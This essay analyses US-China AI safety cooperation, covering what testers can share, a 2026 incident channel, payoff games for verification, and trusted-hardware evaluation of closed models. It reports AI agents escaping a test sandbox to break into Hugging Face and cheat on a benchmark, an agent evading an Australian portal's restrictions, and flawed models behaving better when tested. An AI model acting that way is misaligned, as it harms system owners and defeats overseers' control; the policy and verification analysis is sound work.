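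Besides risk management and incident reporting, RAND suggests discussing "red lines" for dangerous behaviour and how to run a safety institute. The United States might learn more from China about incident reporting than it taught, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a system should work.

Bucknall and colleagues also consider incident standards and safety frameworks suitable for sharing, so they agree with RAND about protocols. They consider verification research suitable too, but RAND's approach would exclude it because it is technical. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same methods anyway, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter. UK AISI and CAISI have since estimated the whole Chinese lag at four to eight months, depending on the test,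 so a secret that gave a lead of two or three months would account for a large part of it.

### What a tester could hand over

Neither work separately examines the things a tester has after finding a failure, but the four risks can be applied to each one.

Testers can usually share a test's design with anyone, except for a description of how they got a model to perform its best on a dangerous task. For example, a Chinese laboratory could copy the published procedure of CAISI's hijacking test without learning any of the attacks.

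Test questions are riskier to share, partly because a developer can train on them and make the test useless. On harmless subjects, a tester can avoid this by sharing only some of them. Suppose a model fails 40% of 200 questions, and the tester sends the developer a random 100. If the repaired model fails 2% of the questions the developer saw and 30% of the rest, it has mostly learned the answers. If it fails about 5% of both, the repair probably works on new questions too. Questions about biological weapons or breaking into real systems should not be shared, since a good list shows which steps experts consider difficult.

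Rivals already share overall failure rates, because testers on both sides publish them. Sharing these rates carries little risk, but a developer can't fix much with them alone, and readers can't interpret them without details of the model and the attacks.

Testers should share a working attack only through coordinated disclosure, and only when the developer has a realistic prospect of fixing the weakness. A tester who worries about China's 48-hour reporting rule could keep the attack, send a general description of the weakness, and offer to test the repaired version. The developer would then have to fix the weakness without seeing the attack, and might need several rounds. A developer that receives a file of attacks from a rival should open it on a computer that isn't connected to the company's network.

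Whether to share a repair depends on how much of it can be explained in a paragraph. The Shanghai laboratory's one-line warning about outside code can be shared with anyone. Sharing a full training method, like sharing a complex nuclear lock, may reveal too much, and the rival may not trust it. Publishing the method at least lets independent researchers check it for tricks. Bucknall and colleagues recommend publishing verification tools too, and rewarding people who find flaws in them.

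Incident reports are riskier to share than RAND's advice implies. Countries can agree on a reporting template at almost no risk, but a completed report may reveal how an attack worked and how the victim set up its systems. Bucknall and colleagues note that any reporting scheme has to specify what information goes to whom and how serious an incident must be to be reported.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what a limited report could contain. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes it as the work of a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. If such a swarm reached a Chinese company, American officials could tell Beijing whose agents they were, which systems they had reached, and that no government had sent them. This information would not help anyone repeat the attack. It might stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an American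 operation, but only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message.

### The incident channel of September 2026

Washington and Beijing have agreed to create a channel for such messages. They had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue but didn't formalise it, according to Lim and Kok.

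By early September the United States wanted to discuss cooperating with China to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks (Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026)). On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls.

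Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. Each describes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text refers to "SI", for super intelligence, and the Chinese text to AI, although according to the White House the leaders had agreed to use the American term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

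The missing details matter more than the choice of words. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, one government might report every hijacked shopping agent while the other reported nothing until a failure caused a power cut.

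The first session of the AI dialogue took place, unusually, under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and He lead those trade talks, which also cover tariffs and investment. Their involvement gives the AI dialogue senior attention, but a dispute over tariffs could easily delay it.

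### What Bessent described, and what followed

Bessent gave the fullest public account in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

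Exchanging practices could mean that officials compare protocols, such as when a company should test a model and who should see the results. Both Bucknall and colleagues and RAND consider this fairly safe. It could also mean that CAISI and a Chinese laboratory exchange actual tests for hacking ability, which falls in the riskiest part of the grid. Bessent's wording allows either, but the first seems far more likely from a government that accuses Chinese companies of copying American models.

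In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the US-China AI dialogue should next take up what developers must do before releasing a system. Discussing such obligations would go further than comparing practices. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so an early agreement on obligations looks unlikely.

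Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the APEC summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the AI result was an agreement on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He applied this once to "any military decisions" and once to major operations, so its scope is unclear (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks.

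The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). It is unclear whether the session took place. The two governments have publicly agreed to create a channel and keep talking, but they haven't publicly shown that anyone has used the channel or exchanged a testing practice.

### Unofficial talks and joint tests

Researchers have been cooperating for much longer. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

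Some of the same people meet in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from countries whose governments may not be talking. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants issue joint statements. At a meeting in Venice, Western and Chinese academics identified methods for verifying claims about AI systems as a possible area for cooperation. The preference for verification research in the grid, which has only Western authors, therefore has some Chinese support. But academics can't commit their governments, and they rarely have the unpublished attacks and training methods that would be hardest to share.

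National safety institutes have cooperated more closely with their allies. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. An international network of such institutes ran a pilot exercise using test software from Britain and Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues mention no Chinese participant in either exercise. In January 2025 RAND wrote that China had no official national counterpart to the American institute, but several Chinese institutions did similar work and could take part in talks.

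A joint test with China could begin with both sides running the same public questions on the same open-weight model and finding out why their scores differ. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and each would learn how far to trust the other's results. The lack of a Chinese counterpart was probably never the main obstacle to joint testing. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, together in July 2026, and their report names no Chinese laboratory as a partner.

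China and the United States both contributed to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Its interim version appeared in May 2024 and involved 30 countries. A review of published research carries little risk for the same reason a protocol does, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may try to influence such reviews to serve their own interests.

### A Chinese framework that others could use

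In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a practical example of a shareable protocol, a framework with six stages that run from identifying risks to governing them. They started from a framework by the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia and looked for every step that assumes a developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. Those steps need replacing when the model's weights are public.

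The main consequence is that open-weight models need a wider safety margin. If a hosted model is fairly good at helping with an attack, its developer may be able to rely on filters and account closures. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model with the same ability is more likely to cause harm, so its developer should act on weaker warning signs in tests. They also warn that customers who retrain a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. Any American company that releases weights faces both problems and could adopt this advice without giving Z.ai anything.

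The framework's omission of loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes human direction, is hard to justify. The stated reason is that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes this risk worse. But the framework also stresses that nobody can recall released weights, so if a downloaded agent began to escape human direction, its developer couldn't shut it down the way it could a hosted one. This is an argument and not evidence, but it seems a good enough reason to include the risk.

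Z.ai also helped write rules that would apply to its own releases. The rules may still be good, and outsiders can check whether the company follows them when its next model is ready.

### Will anyone pick up the phone?

Lim and Kok call the record of direct lines between the United States and China patchy and say it is unclear how the new incident channel would improve on it. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

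Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says an incident hotline doesn't depend on strategic trust, because it only requires both sides to accept that they have vulnerabilities in common. He wants named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. These would help if an alert failed because nobody knew whom to call, but would do little if a government preferred to stay silent while it decided how to react.

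Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to build a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Defence officials from the two countries held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and a military working group on dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). But a planned memorandum on preventing military accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it. An AI channel could build the same habit with small, regular exchanges, such as a monthly test message or a report on an incident that is already public.

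### Copying and containment

Many Americans doubt that they should share anything with companies they suspect of theft. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the alert system, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. The suspicion of theft is a strong argument against giving those firms a training method, but a weak one against sending them an incident alert, which contains no model outputs to copy.

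China objects that American talk of safety serves to keep it behind. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), complained that Washington promotes AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. Four days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. On 1 December China's commerce ministry described limits on remote computing as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. It also objected to US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to 聯合新聞網's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批* (2026). Bessent leads both the American side of the dialogue and the Treasury, which has sanctioned some of the companies the dialogue concerns.

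Other Americans have made the suspicion more plausible. In his September essay, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown for the sake of safety and described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably, and correctly, conclude that the United States wants both safety and a permanent lead. Former American officials add to the suspicion when they recommend the talks as a source of intelligence, as Chow reported they do.

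But Beijing hasn't treated containment as a reason to refuse talks. The China Daily editorial called for more dialogue and for putting cooperation before competition. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue the AI dialogue, though he wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for global rules (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). On 4 December he warned against a "technological iron curtain" (Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026)). China can hold both positions as long as the talks stay on subjects that don't slow its companies down, such as alerts about runaway agents or a common form for reporting incidents. A shared rule that delays the release of powerful models would be much harder for Beijing to accept, because the country that is behind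 would suspect that the rule was meant to slow it down.

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, raised the objection that has been answered least. He considers the channel easy to set up, but told Lim and Kok that it has no role for private companies, which will keep seeking an advantage whatever their governments agree. Companies are also the first to know when one of their models misbehaves. If OpenAI or Z.ai takes three days to decide whether to tell its own government, a direct line between Washington and Beijing won't shorten that delay.

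## Should safety claims be verified internationally?

An alert about a runaway agent helps only if the government that receives it believes it. The same is true when a Chinese laboratory states that its new model refuses to help with weapons, or when an American company states that its agents can't leave their test environment. Verification means checking that a claim like this is true without relying on the claimant's word. The argument for doing it between countries has four premises:

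- Failures in one country's AI systems harm people in other countries.
- Developers and their governments have reasons to overstate how safe their systems are.
- Outside testing reaches only models that developers have already released.
- A state that can't check whether its rival is being careful has less reason to be careful itself.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about cross-border harm. The claim about restraint is the hardest to test because it depends on what each government thinks it would gain by hurrying.

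### The agents that got out in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a public benchmark of how well agents turn software flaws into working attacks. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had weakened their refusals for the test. The models could reach the outside world only through a program for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and got onto the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke into it to cheat on the test.

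Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this attack alone is weak evidence that failures cross borders. The Australian case is stronger evidence. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian government portal for health statistics refused some of its requests. The agent got around the restrictions, read non-public files and wrote new files to an internal server. Nobody has found that it read individual medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* calls its contents non-sensitive.

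OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach, on 11 August, then waited another 30 days before writing to a public mailbox meant for vulnerability reports. An agreed duty to report could have shortened the 30 days. It's much less likely that foreign inspectors would have noticed the breach in June, since OpenAI's own staff missed it until August.

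Other developers had similar trouble that summer. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists three organisations that Anthropic's models compromised, and tests in which Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 went beyond what the testers had intended. But an incident between the United States and China was still hypothetical in mid-November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

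So far, bystanders have the strongest claim under this premise. Australia was one of 22 countries that called for global oversight of AI on 21 September. Two days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for strong global standards.

### Is a developer's word enough?

Outside checks are useful whether a developer is hiding a failure or is honestly mistaken about its safeguards. A developer that admits a failure may lose customers, and a government that wants its companies to sell abroad has little reason to publicise their flaws. The Hugging Face attack may be an example of an honest mistake. When OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped, it described the test environment as "highly isolated", which its engineers presumably believed before the test.

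After an incident, the developer also holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for the agent's complete records so that independent researchers could investigate (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*).

Developers don't always give in to these incentives. DeepSeek and Z.ai, for example, have both publicised risks in their own models. The incentives are a reason to check a developer's claims, but they don't prove that the claims are false.

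Governments also make safety claims, and some are impossible to check. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Governments also have a reason to exaggerate the failures of a rival's models, so an inspector from a rival state would also be biased. Verification can settle a claim only if both sides can reproduce the result.

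### Who sees a model before its release?

The premise that outside testers have access only to released models is too strong. It holds for testers from a rival state, but NIST and UK AISI examine some unreleased models by agreement, and nonprofits such as METR now work inside American laboratories. The developers invited all of these organizations, and none is from a rival state.

That limit matters because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model with weakened refusals, running in an internal test. A Chinese laboratory testing OpenAI's public models in July could not have examined that model.

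Chinese developers are no more open to rivals. According to Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and can require a security assessment before a public service starts. Zhao also described a national framework that covers models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. An American official who wants to know how a model in training behaves therefore has to trust the laboratory or the Chinese state.

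### Two games of care and haste

Whether checking a rival encourages restraint depends on what a country gains by hurrying while its rival is careful. Suppose two countries each choose between care, which means testing thoroughly and delaying a release when the results are bad, and haste, which means skipping both steps. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one country, and the same table applies to the other.

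| Your choice | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3 | 0 |
| Haste, in the assurance game | 2 | 1 |
| Haste, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |

In the assurance game, a careful country does best if its rival is careful too. Let *p* be the probability that a country assigns to its rival taking care. The expected payoff is 3*p* for care and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* for haste, so care is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 50%. At 60%, the expected payoff is 1.8 for care and 1.6 for haste. At 40%, it is 1.2 for care and 1.4 for haste, so two countries that would both prefer to be careful may both hurry because neither trusts the other enough.

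Credible information is therefore enough to change the outcome, but a promise alone isn't credible. Even a rival that plans to hurry gets 2 instead of 1 if you are careful, so it would promise to be careful too. The information has to be something that a hasty developer would struggle to produce, such as a checked result from a demanding test.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from haste is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that your rival is careful. This is 1 more than the expected payoff from care, whatever *p* is. Learning that your rival is careful therefore doesn't give you a reason to be careful too, because you would gain by taking advantage of their care.

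Detection can change this. Suppose both countries have promised care, and a country that the other catches cheating receives 1 instead of 4, because its rival starts hurrying too. If the chance of detection is *d*, a country that cheats receives 4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d* on average, while keeping the promise gives it 3. Cheating no longer has an advantage once *d* reaches one third. Inspectors could reach that level with quite poor methods. If each inspection has a 10% chance of catching a cheat, independently of the others, four inspections have a 34% chance of catching it at least once.

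A detection rate of one third is enough only if the rival is certain to keep its own promise. If the rival keeps it with probability *p*, being careful is the better choice only when the detection rate *d* multiplied by *p* is at least one third. At *p* = 50%, inspectors therefore need to catch two cheats in three. False alarms raise the requirement too. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country 10% of the time, and it then receives the same payoff of 1 as a caught cheat, detection has to reach 40% even when the rival is certain to keep its promise.

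The size of the payoff from rushing matters most. If rushing against a careful rival has a payoff of 10 instead of 4, cheating remains worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches 7/9, or about 78%.

### Which game do policymakers believe in?

Trump appears to believe that the prize for winning the AI race is large. The German Marshall Fund quotes a post in which he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 26 September, two days after his summit with Xi, he told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

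In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent people in every field, is worth less than it seems. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff for both countries rushing, because a race makes catastrophes more likely. This produces the second game above. They then lower the payoff for rushing alone from 4 to 3, because a country that falls behind can steal its rival's models or sabotage its data centres, and a country that rushes may lose control of its own systems.

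Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that haste is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. With the prize at 3, haste ties with care if the rival is certain to be careful, and beats it if there is any doubt. The prize has to fall below 3 before reassurance can make care the better choice. The two authors warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but this problem depends only on the order, which includes the tie.

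Their better argument is that by racing, a country may convince its rival that it has to race too. They also doubt that China was racing when they wrote. If they are right, Washington could push China into the race it fears by racing itself.

The United States currently leads China in AI by several months, but this lead hasn't allowed it to dominate China. This is limited evidence of how much a lead is worth, because one of the same length might be worth much more once AI does most AI research.

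An official who sees the rivalry as an assurance game can ask for fairly little: checked test results, comparisons of procedure and perhaps some visits. One who sees a prisoner's dilemma needs inspectors who can catch a rival that is trying to hide something, early enough for a response to cancel the rival's gain. An official who thinks the winner will dominate the world will find almost no inspection good enough. I suspect that much of the disagreement about verification comes from disagreement about how much the winner would gain, and no evidence from either capital contradicts this.

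### The case against

Inspection gives a rival a reason to enter a company's buildings, and an inspector who confirms how the company tests its models will also learn something about its chips, security and training methods. Beijing has grounds for suspicion because, as Chow reported, some former American officials valued AI safety talks as a source of intelligence. Washington has the same worry about companies it accuses of copying American models.

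A country could also open one laboratory to inspectors and train its most dangerous model somewhere else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, shows what it would take to prevent this. Its draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took, and require approval for runs above 10²². Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

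The arithmetic supports a limit of 16 H100s, which at half their maximum speed would need roughly two to four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But several hidden groups of chips working together would need less time, and better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which is much harder than counting chips.

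Verification could even make people less safe if the tests are weak, because a company with a certificate may give its agents more to do. Suppose half of all new models have a dangerous flaw, and a test finds it in 60% of those models and never fails a sound one. Of 100 models, 50 sound ones and 20 flawed ones pass, so 29% of the models with a certificate are dangerous. That figure stays the same even if inspectors prove that every certificate is genuine. It would be higher if flawed models recognised the test and behaved better during it.

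Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they admit that under their treaty the United States would give up its lead in AI altogether. Trump thinks those who want brakes on AI are trying to "stop our progress".

Finally, neither government has accepted a limit that anyone could verify, so there is little reason to build an inspectorate. On 14 September, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed the American warnings as fearmongering the same day.

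### Checking a test is easier than checking a pause

Most of these objections are much stronger against verifying a pause than against verifying a test result. To verify a result, an inspector has to establish that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, and the developer will help because it wants to prove this. Inspectors verifying a pause have to establish that nobody in the country is training a forbidden model, and anyone who is will try to mislead them.

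The secret-project objection therefore doesn't undermine a claim about one named model, but it makes the claim less useful, because a rival can't learn anything about an undeclared model from a declared model's good score. Such a claim may still be enough to raise the rival's confidence above 50% in the assurance game, but it would leave most ways of cheating open in the prisoner's dilemma.

Checking one result also reveals less information than searching a country's data centres, and technical methods may reduce the exposure further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, so inspection may add less risk than it seems. But inspectors who talk to a company's engineers might learn how it made a model, which stealing the weights wouldn't necessarily reveal.

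The objection about weak tests has no complete answer, but a certificate can at least state which attacks the testers tried and how hard they tried. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, usually resisted the published hijacking attacks but not the new ones that CAISI and UK AISI wrote for it. A certificate that said "resists known attacks" instead of "safe" would have warned buyers of that risk.

A country can prove a safety test result without slowing down or handing over its training methods, so fear of losing a lead is a weak objection to verification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks.

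The governments' statements in September also do not rule out checks of this kind. Both governments rejected calls for slower development, but within two weeks they agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Zhao reads the Chinese statement as a response to how Americans had framed the threat, rather than a position on any particular mechanism.

### Where the parties stand

| Party | Limits on development | Checks on safety claims |
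|---|---|---|
| US government | Rejects them | Nominally voluntary review of American models before release; willing to exchange testing practices |
| Chinese government | Rejects calls for a slowdown, but wants more regulation and human control | Its own regulators inspect; outside evaluators have no continuing role |
| OpenAI | Supports pacing the most advanced development | Common international standards, which each government would apply as it chose |
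| Anthropic | Supports pacing, along with chip controls on China | An independent evaluator inside each laboratory |
| Scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety | May become necessary as AI advances | Joint research on verification methods |
| Supporters of a treaty against superintelligence | A halt, possibly for decades | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers |

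The United States publicly hardened its position in November, when Trump said at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that it opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. That seems to rule out an international inspectorate, but perhaps not an arrangement between two governments. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi, by contrast, called for AI to remain under human control.

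Beijing speaks more favorably of international rules, but it hasn't offered to let foreigners check a Chinese laboratory. Its fear of containment makes such an offer less likely. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, in *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, notes that Chinese state media accuse Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. China would have to let a country that was openly trying to hold it back verify its restraint.

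The laboratories agree on more than the governments do. On 28 July leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In September OpenAI proposed common standards for measuring how much AI research AI systems do on their own, overseeing that research, classifying incidents and judging safeguards. But Rai reports that OpenAI didn't want the standards to become licensing requirements automatically. These standards would make companies' claims comparable, which verification requires, but a company could adopt all of them and still be the only one assessing its own results.

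Since the dialogues' Venice meeting, scientists from both countries have examined in more detail how verification might work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Chinese and Western authors discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They present this as preparation for more capable systems that may need stricter measures, and they acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University likewise wants practical cooperation alongside competition.

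The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, proposes a less demanding approach called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would strengthen its own safety work, and the two would share selected warnings and testing methods. Neither would have to verify anything about the other, which makes the approach easy to start but of little use to an official who thinks the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

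In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an option between such exchanges and a halt. National regulators would oversee large training runs, and an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would check the regulators. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips are practical to control because many steps in their supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the incentive works only if the United States is willing to sell China the chips once China complies, and American policy has been moving away from such sales.

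A treaty that halts superintelligence has the least political support. Chan calls any kind of arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist. They propose reaching their treaty in stages, so its supporters can for now work on the same problem as the scientists who want only research on verification. Both groups need a way to check claims about closed models that the models' owners would accept.

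## How could a safety test be verified without exposing the model?

Suppose an American company claims that its closed model gave harmful help on at most 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a Chinese government laboratory wants to check. The laboratory could send its own requests through the API, but the company would see them and could train its next model to refuse exactly those. The company could instead hand over the weights, but they are its most valuable property. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, an American nonprofit that builds software for computing on private data, says that every earlier outside test of a closed model carried one of these risks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good test has to protect both the company's model and the tester's requests,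 and finds current methods particularly weak at protecting the requests.

### Five parts of the claim

The company's claim holds only if five things are true, and each needs its own evidence.

| What has to be true | How it could be false | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| The run used the model the company named | The company ran a more cautious version | A fingerprint of the model, published in advance |
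| Customers get the same model | The company switched models after the test | A comparison of the model in use with the fingerprint |
| The run used the agreed test | Someone dropped the hardest requests or changed the grading | Fingerprints of the requests and the grading program |
| Nobody altered the result | Someone turned failures into refusals | A signature from the machine, and repeated runs |
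| The test measures the risk | The requests were too easy, or the model recognised the test | Better tests, since cryptography can't help |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the first four nearly solved in theory for basic tests, though perhaps not on existing chips. They are much less optimistic about the fifth.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a scheme like this is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will target that part. If inspectors would catch an altered score 99% of the time but a switched model only 20% of the time, a company that wants to cheat will switch the model.

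### Before the run

The company first publishes a hash of its model, which serves as a fingerprint. The hash comes from a function newer than SHA-1 with no known collisions, meaning nobody has found two different files that produce the same hash. Anyone who later has the model file can compute the hash again and compare. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The technique is decades old, and a server can hash a terabyte of weights in minutes.

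The fingerprint has to cover more than the weights, because filters, system prompts and settings for how long a model reasons also affect its answers. The company should hash those too, along with the software that runs the model. But every update produces a new fingerprint, and a hash can't show whether the company corrected a spelling mistake or removed a safeguard. This matters because, as Scher and Thiergart note, developers often change a model between outside testing and release. They suggest a tamper-proof log of changes, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a limited amount. Making such a log secure enough is still an unsolved problem.

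The two sides then agree on the test. They could publish the grading program and 200 of the 1,000 requests, so that the company knows what kind of test it is accepting and can check that the program doesn't copy the weights. The laboratory keeps the other 800 requests secret but publishes a hash of each one before the run, which stops it from substituting harder requests later. It has to add random text to each request before hashing, because otherwise the company could guess likely requests and compare their hashes with the published ones.

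### During the run

The usual proposal is to run the test on secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a processor that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change them. The processor also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a description of the software it has loaded.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system, built at the University of Cambridge, for testing a model without showing the tester its weights or the company the test. The processor starts the agreed software, creates new encryption keys for the run, and signs a statement that links the keys to the software. Both sides check the signature. The company then encrypts its weights, and the tester encrypts the test, so that only this run can open them. The processor runs the test in an isolated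 area, produces a single overall result, and signs a record linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The record goes into a public log.

Only the score and the signed record leave the machine. A score between 0 and 1,000 contains about 10 bits of information, far too little to reveal a useful part of the model.

This secrecy makes grading errors harder to find. OpenAI caught its grader's mistakes about Claude only by reading the answers, which nobody can do if only the score is released. The two sides could agree to release a random sample of requests and answers afterwards, but the laboratory couldn't use those requests again.

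The Cambridge prototype was slow because it used ordinary processors instead of AI chips. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) per second, while an unprotected AI chip produced 202. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the secure hardware and $0.12 on the AI chip, about 48 times as much. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, which matches its prices for an ordinary processor without the protection. The team also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed version scored 51% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59% for the full version. A company that compressed its model for a safety test would have to show that the compressed version was as dangerous as the original.

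Newer chips have removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With careful configuration, the protection slowed the models by only about 1 to 3%, though with standard software it could slow them by 30 to 40%. They also ran a model of 229 billion parameters across several protected chips, whereas Nvidia's previous generation could protect only one chip at a time. Both work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test security.

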